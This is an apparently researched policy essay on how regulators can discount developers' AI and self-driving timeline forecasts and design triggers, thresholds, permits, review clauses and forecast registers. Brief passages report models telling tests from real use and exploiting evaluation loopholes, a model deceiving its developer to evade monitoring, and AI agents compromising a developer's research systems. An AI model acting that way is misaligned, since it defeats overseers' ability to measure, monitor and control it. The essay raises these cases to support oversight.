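The Treasury has officials calculate "switching values", the points at which a change in one assumption would reverse a decision. If being late is four times as bad as being early, the regulator should start now if the multiple is below about 2.6. The carmakers' estimated median is 2.2, so someone who thinks OpenAI will prove as unreliable as the car industry should still start now. For a multiple of 3, the decision switches when being late is about six and a half times as bad as being early.

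Lead time matters as much as the discount. If a rule on automated research could bind companies within a year, as California's SB 53 roughly did, t would be 26 months instead of 50, and the chances would fall to 41%, 15% and 1%. At a 20% threshold, only a regulator who took OpenAI's date at face value would need to start immediately.

Legislators cannot get the ratio of the two costs from any forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and reach different conclusions because they weigh the risks differently. Legislators who state their ratios will often find that they disagree about the ratio, not about when the technology will arrive.

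### Dates that are too late

The same procedure works when a speaker has reason to make a technology sound distant, except that m is below 1. Suppose a company facing a costly rule says that a capability is five years away, and the rule would take three years. Then w is 60 months and t is 36. If the claim is taken at face value (m = 1) and s is 0.5, the chance that the capability arrives before the rule is 15%, which is under the 20% threshold. If such capabilities typically arrive in half the stated time, m is 0.5 and the chance is 64%.

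A suitable m is hard to find, because few people have collected and scored company forecasts that turned out to be too late. The carmakers' date for exhaust controls in California was a model year too late, but that is one case. The evidence about researchers is better. In 2022, more than 700 AI experts answered a survey about when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk reports that nine of the milestones were judged to have come earlier than predicted and none later. ChatGPT reached five of them about three months after the survey, although the experts had expected them to take between four and ten years. Those are wait multiples below 0.1, but the experts weren't defending a product, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a cautious company's forecast is wrong by as much.

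With so little data, it helps to find the assumption that makes the predicted date late. Paul Perrone, who runs a self-driving technology company, argues that cars able to drive anywhere could be several decades away and that vehicles on restricted sites will come much sooner. A company that sells vehicles for restricted sites would benefit if customers believed this. In *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, Perrone (2024) assumes that a car able to drive anywhere needs 1,000 times as much computing power as cars had in 2024, and that this power doubles every two and a half years. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or 25 years. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the wait would be 15 years.

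His estimates of how much testing the cars need are even more sensitive, because they depend on how quickly failures become rarer as a car drives further. With one plausible rate of improvement, the cars must drive four trillion miles, a little more than Americans drive in a year. With a slower rate that he also considers plausible, they need about 10²¹ miles, which would take all the drivers in America some 300 million years. A forecast that varies this widely is of little use to a regulator, whatever the forecaster's motives.

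This claim also needs restating. Perrone was writing about Level 5, so his forecast could be right even though Waymo was already carrying passengers in driverless taxis. A city that heard only "several decades" would have been unprepared for those taxis.

### Small samples, strategic speakers and faster progress

The carmakers' table has 16 predictions, many of them influenced by one another, and the median for AI rests on nine. Such samples arguably can't establish a discount, but using no discount means choosing a multiple of 1, which has no better support. It is more honest to account for the uncertainty about m by making s larger. If the regulator's uncertainty about the median equals the spread of individual forecasts around it, both 0.5, the combined spread is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71. With a multiple of 3, the chance that the automated researcher comes before the rule then rises from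 13% to 22%, above the 20% threshold.

So a regulator can wait to start on the rule if it is confident that OpenAI will take three times as long as promised, but should start now if it only suspects this. The carmakers' record also suggests that a spread of 0.5 is too narrow. A lognormal curve fitted to their 16 multiples, with the unmet predictions treated as minimums, has a median of about 2.3 and a spread of about 0.8. With those figures, OpenAI's researcher has a 36% chance of arriving before the rule.

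Developers could also learn the discount and adjust for it. If regulators always multiply the promised wait by 1.5, a company that wants them to plan for 30 months can say 20. Fixed corrections fail in Crawford and Sobel's model for the same reason. Regulators can protect themselves by calculating the discount from statements made to other audiences and by giving weight to outside forecasts, which the developer doesn't control. They should also recalculate it regularly, so that if a company starts adjusting its dates, its multiple eventually changes too.

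If regulators stretch every forecast date by half, a company that gains from delay can give an honest forecast and still get extra time without rules. The multiplier m should therefore depend on which way the speaker's interest lies and should never be the same for every speaker.

The most serious difficulty is that past errors may be a poor guide when progress speeds up. The AI experts surveyed in 2016 predicted dates that were too early about as often as too late, so anyone using their record to correct the 2022 survey would have left its dates alone, and those dates were too late for all nine milestones. Asterisk suggests that the experts were partly giving the same number of years whenever anyone asked. The typical predicted date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys. This habit causes small errors while progress is slow, but large ones when a milestone that experts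 still put five years away is only months away.

Specialist forecasters have also revised their dates quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author moved the median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group's previous forecast. A regulator who had planned around late 2029 would have lost more than a year of expected preparation time.

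This is a good reason to give recent errors more weight than old ones. Todd found that his forecasts improved once he stopped expecting a return to the slower pre-2024 trend. But there are few recent errors, so a regulator who relied on them alone might mistake one extraordinary year for a lasting change.

A regulator can measure the error in a developer's timeline before the deadline arrives. The AI Futures Project compares actual progress with the scenario in *AI 2027* and adjusts the remaining dates to match. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. A regulator could do the same with OpenAI if the company published the capabilities it expected its agents to have at six-month intervals until March 2028. If the agents took nine months to reach the level expected at six, the multiple so far would be 1.5.

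## Writing rules that depend less on predicted dates

Two sensible regulators can discount the same forecast and reach very different dates, so it helps to write rules that still work if the technology arrives early or late. Legislators can make a duty begin with an event instead of on a set date. They can also give an agency powers to use when needed, or let a law lapse if the forecast behind it proves wrong.

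### Staged permits

California lets a company move to the next stage of testing or deployment only after it produces the required evidence, so the state doesn't have to predict when driverless cars will be ready. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the current steps. A manufacturer first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy them commercially. It must drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase and write a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Robotaxi companies must also meet the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new rules don't change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

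If self-driving cars arrive late, the permits for later stages go unused, and if they arrive early, companies still can't skip a stage. But the regulator needs staff who can judge a safety case, because the mileage required at each stage proves very little. Twenty-five cars driving 100 miles a day would cover the required 50,000 miles in 20 days. Human drivers cause about one death per 80 million miles, so a car ten times as deadly would have a 99% chance of driving that distance without killing anyone.

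Minor collisions provide slightly more evidence. At Waymo's recent rate in California, six per million miles, a company would expect 0.3 collisions in a phase. A company whose cars crashed five times as often would expect 1.5, but would still have a 22% chance of finishing the phase with none.

Staged permits also fail when legislators or officials leave out a stage. Until April 2026, California had no permit for self-driving vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more, so a company could not apply for one however safe its lorry was. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that driverless lorries advanced significantly in states such as Texas but remained effectively barred in California. The new rules allow lorries but require 500,000 miles of driving per phase.

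### Compute thresholds and why they age

A permit can keep an unready robotaxi off public roads, but an AI model can do harm before its developer releases it. Legislators have mostly relied on triggers that apply to the model itself. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

Engineers estimate that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion, or about 10²⁵ operations. That is the EU's threshold, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. California's threshold is ten times higher, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

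| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| What counts | All computation used for training | The original training, later fine-tuning and other material changes |
| Adjustments | The Commission can add a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact | The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
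| Who can change the threshold | The Commission | The state legislature |

Companies above the EU threshold can also try to show that their model doesn't pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it begins training a model that it intends to take past the compute threshold, whereas a test of ability can't be run until there is a model to test.

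But compute measures what went into a model, and how much ability a given amount of compute produces keeps changing. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take only an eighth as much in 2026, well below the EU's threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power on each answer. SB 53 counts the compute used in later training, but neither it nor the EU's law counts the compute a model uses while answering.

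More companies can now afford to train models that pass the EU's threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The threshold dates from 2023, so many of these models may be well behind the best ones.

Legislators who want to catch dangerous abilities should lower the threshold as methods improve, while those who want to catch only the most advanced models should raise it as budgets grow. Both laws favour the second aim. The EU's thresholds have to "reflect the state of the art", and California's Department of Technology must recommend definitions that fit frontier models. A model dangerous enough to regulate in 2025 could therefore fall outside either law by 2028 without having become any safer.

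Changing the threshold is slow even where the law makes it easy. The Commission can do it by delegated act, without a new law. France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission made a review a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the text in force in late July still had 10²⁵. In California, the Department of Technology can only make recommendations, which are due every year from January 2027. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed, would have been more flexible because it had a state agency update the definition by regulation each year.

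Any fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Many French labour rules start when a firm has 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of firms with 49. An AI company could likewise stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. A leading developer would probably not give up a better model to avoid paperwork, but a smaller one might. SB 53 makes this harder by counting later training and combining the revenue of affiliated companies. In Europe, the Commission's power to extend the rules to smaller models also helps.

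### Capability triggers

A trigger based on what a model can do avoids the problem of changing efficiency, as long as someone can measure that ability. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers AI companies sample triggers, each with its own precautions. One applies to a model that can succeed half the time at realistic machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or that more than doubles researchers' speed. A company would need stronger protection against theft before developing such a model, and a safety case approved by a governance board and an outside organisation before using it internally.

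METR last updated this draft in August 2025. By February 2026, the best models could complete eight-hour tasks half the time in METR's tests, which mainly cover software rather than machine learning specifically. A legislature that had adopted this trigger as an early warning might have had only six months to prepare.

Other dangers, such as biological weapons, are harder to quantify. For these weapons, METR's draft uses three existing models as reference points because their developers had already taken precautions against this danger. It treats any model with similar scores on related tests as having reached the same level, unless better evidence shows otherwise.

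The tests quickly become too easy to measure further progress. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the level of human experts. A rule set to take effect at 80% would have done so, but the test could then have shown little about further progress.

A trigger may also never take effect. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. A law can reduce both problems by defining the ability in general terms and letting an independent evaluator replace the questions. It should also specify what happens when a model cheats, or the company can choose the interpretation it prefers.

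Companies may use a powerful model internally for months before release, so the timing of required tests matters too. SB 53 requires a public report when a company makes a new model available to outsiders. For internal use, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Three months is a long time if the model is helping to build its successor. METR's draft would have companies run lighter tests during development, for instance at each doubling of effective compute, and again before the model runs important internal operations.

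A trigger can also be met before the regulator is ready. The European Commission tried to prevent this when it proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties would have started no more than six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were available. This would have protected companies from duties they couldn't yet fulfil, but it would have tied the start to the regulator's progress rather than to the danger. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead.

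A better solution may be to write a simple fallback into the law. If the trigger fires before the detailed standards exist, the law could limit a company to serving a small group of vetted users until the standards are ready. Some companies have voluntarily adopted a version of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to stop deploying or developing a model if a dangerous capability emerges before the right safeguards are in place. However, these companies usually decide for themselves whether the trigger has fired.

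Sarma and colleagues are wary of triggers that automatically set a particular response, because people argue about what a threshold means even after a model has crossed it. They would use different kinds of evidence for different policies. Security rules should respond to a demonstrated capability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Support for displaced workers can wait for signs of job losses, but governments need to set up the programmes in advance.

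### Standing powers with reporting duties

Triggers work only for dangers that someone has anticipated. For other dangers, a legislature can give an agency broad powers now and require companies to send it the data it needs to exercise those powers. An agency with such powers can act quickly, as California's did when it suspended Cruise 22 days after one of the company's cars hit a pedestrian.

The state's 2026 rules add options between banning a fleet and doing nothing. The DMV can limit how many cars a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. Local emergency officials can order cars to stay out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct any cars already inside to leave. Companies must also report system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and miles driven.

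Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to AI models and recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but it doesn't authorise the state to halt a model's development or release.

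Its definition of an incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. AI agents could therefore compromise their developer's research systems, as they did at OpenAI in July 2026, without necessarily creating a duty to report.

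Standing powers depend on the agency's willingness to use them. The DMV that stopped Cruise in three weeks let Tesla use a misleading name for its driver assistance for years. An agency also needs enough specialists to read the reports, and companies need some protection against arbitrary decisions, such as a right to a quick appeal. These powers work best when harm builds gradually or the agency can reverse it. If a single event could be catastrophic, even an agency that can act within days may be too late.

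### Review and expiry dates

A law that relies on a forecast can include a date for checking whether the forecast was right. A review clause keeps the law in force while officials reconsider it, whereas a sunset clause ends the law unless legislators renew it. Legislators should use a review clause if a gap in the rules could lead to deaths, and a sunset clause if the main danger is an unnecessary restriction.

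The SELF DRIVE Act of 2017 would have been a good candidate for an expiry clause. Congress could have made the bill's limits on the states' powers expire on 31 December 2021, the deadline several companies had set themselves, unless at least 1,000 cars were carrying the public without drivers. The companies would then have kept their single national rule only if their forecast was right.

Expiry clauses can fail because legislators renew a law without much thought, or because they can't agree and let a useful one lapse. American surveillance law has examples of both. Congress set 16 provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. In March 2020, three surveillance powers lapsed when the House and Senate couldn't agree on how to extend them.

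Late reviews also put companies that prepare on time at a disadvantage. The EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the high-risk duties, on 24 July 2026, nine days before they were due to start. A company that had prepared on time had already paid for work that its less careful competitors could now put off. If legislators hold the review at least a year before a deadline, companies can adjust their plans and have less reason to delay preparing in the hope of a postponement.

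### Forecast registers

A review needs a record of what everyone expected, which a forecast register could provide. Developers would file probabilities for specific events, along with the tests for deciding whether each event has happened, and an independent body would score the forecasts.

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 creates such a register. The nearest equivalent is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which experts wrote to help companies comply with the AI Act. Under the code, companies define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The EU's AI Office gets unredacted access to a company's safety framework within five business days after the company confirms it.

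METR's draft includes a form where a company fills in the probability that it will pass its current tier within a stated number of months. The company also gives the dates by which it thinks that chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

The code falls short of a register in several ways. European Commission guidance describes it as voluntary. Companies define their own tiers, nobody has to score the estimates, and confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the AI Office, so outsiders can't readily score them either. The code also reasonably treats information about future developments as subject to change, but a register would have to keep the original estimate.

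An entry for hacking ability might look like this. The company and its numbers are invented, and the test is a harder version of one in METR's draft.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | One of the company's models, released or not, can do hacking tasks that take a typical human expert 40 hours |
| Test | An outside evaluator sets 50 unpublished tasks, and the model completes at least 40 without human help or cheating |
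| Filed | 1 January 2027 |
| Chance by 30 June 2027 | 15% |
| Chance by 31 December 2027 | 45% |
| Chance by 31 December 2028 | 80% |
| Main assumption | The company's computing power doubles each year |
| Testing | Every three months, including on unreleased models |
| If the company refuses a test | The scorer treats the capability as reached |
| Revisions | Every six months, with the first estimate still scored |

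Suppose a model passes in March 2028. The first two dates count as 0 and the third as 1, so the company's Brier score is (0.15² + 0.45² + 0.2²) ÷ 3, or about 0.09. A rival that filed 5%, 10% and 30% to seem further from danger would have scored a worse 0.17. The three dates all concern one capability, so the scorer would need entries on many capabilities before drawing conclusions about either company.

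The Brier score rewards honesty. If a company believes that the chance of an event is q but files p, its expected score is:

**Expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)**

The company can't change the second part, so it gets its best expected score by filing what it believes, which makes the first part zero. If it thinks the chance is 60% but files 20%, its expected score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40. But a bad score matters less to a company than avoiding an expensive duty, so the register would need consequences, such as more frequent inspections for companies whose estimates are regularly too late.

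The law might also penalise dishonest entries. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. This is stricter than the safe harbour from investors' lawsuits, where a sincere belief can be enough to avoid liability. No court has settled how SB 53's rule applies to forecasts.

A developer can also influence the outcome by delaying a model or by training it on tasks like those in the test. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and recommend tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. Including outside forecasters in the register would show whether developers' private information makes their forecasts more accurate. The register would take years to become useful, so it can't help much with a rule needed next year.

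### When a trigger comes too late

A trigger gives a regulator some warning, but the warning has to last at least as long as the work that remains. For an ability that doubles at a steady rate, the latest safe trigger is:

**Trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)**

Suppose a legislature wants a rule in force by the time AI has a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a skilled person 160 hours, or about a month of work. Suppose also that the length of task AI can manage doubles every six months.

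| Work left when the trigger fires | Lead time | Latest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing a finished rule into force | 3 months | Tasks of about 113 hours |
| Writing the details under an existing law | 1 year | 40 hours |
| Passing a law and then writing the details | 3 years | 2.5 hours |

The best models could already manage tasks of about six hours in 2025. A legislature that planned to start a three-year process when the trigger fired would therefore have been too late. It would have to start from an expected date, which is uncertain.

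Even a trigger that looks early enough depends on a forecast of how fast progress will be. If the doubling time fell to three months, a trigger at 40 hours would give six months' warning, and a rule that took a year would arrive six months late. Some dangers may also have no measurable warning sign.

Legislators can avoid much of this problem by using a forecast to decide when to write the rule and a trigger to decide when it takes effect. They can then do the slow work of writing the rule before the trigger is met. If the technology comes late, they mainly lose the time spent writing, though officials should review the rule before using it in case its drafters guessed wrong about what would need regulating.

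| What the regulator is unsure about | Most suitable option |
|---|---|
| When each company's product will be safe enough | Staged permits |
| Which new models need scrutiny before anyone can test them | A compute threshold |
| When a known and measurable danger will arrive | A capability trigger, with the rule already written |
| What kind of harm will occur | Standing powers with reporting duties |
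| Whether the forecast behind a law is right | A review or expiry date |
| How far to trust developers' future estimates | A forecast register |
| Whether there will be enough warning to prepare | A fixed start date, based on a discounted forecast |
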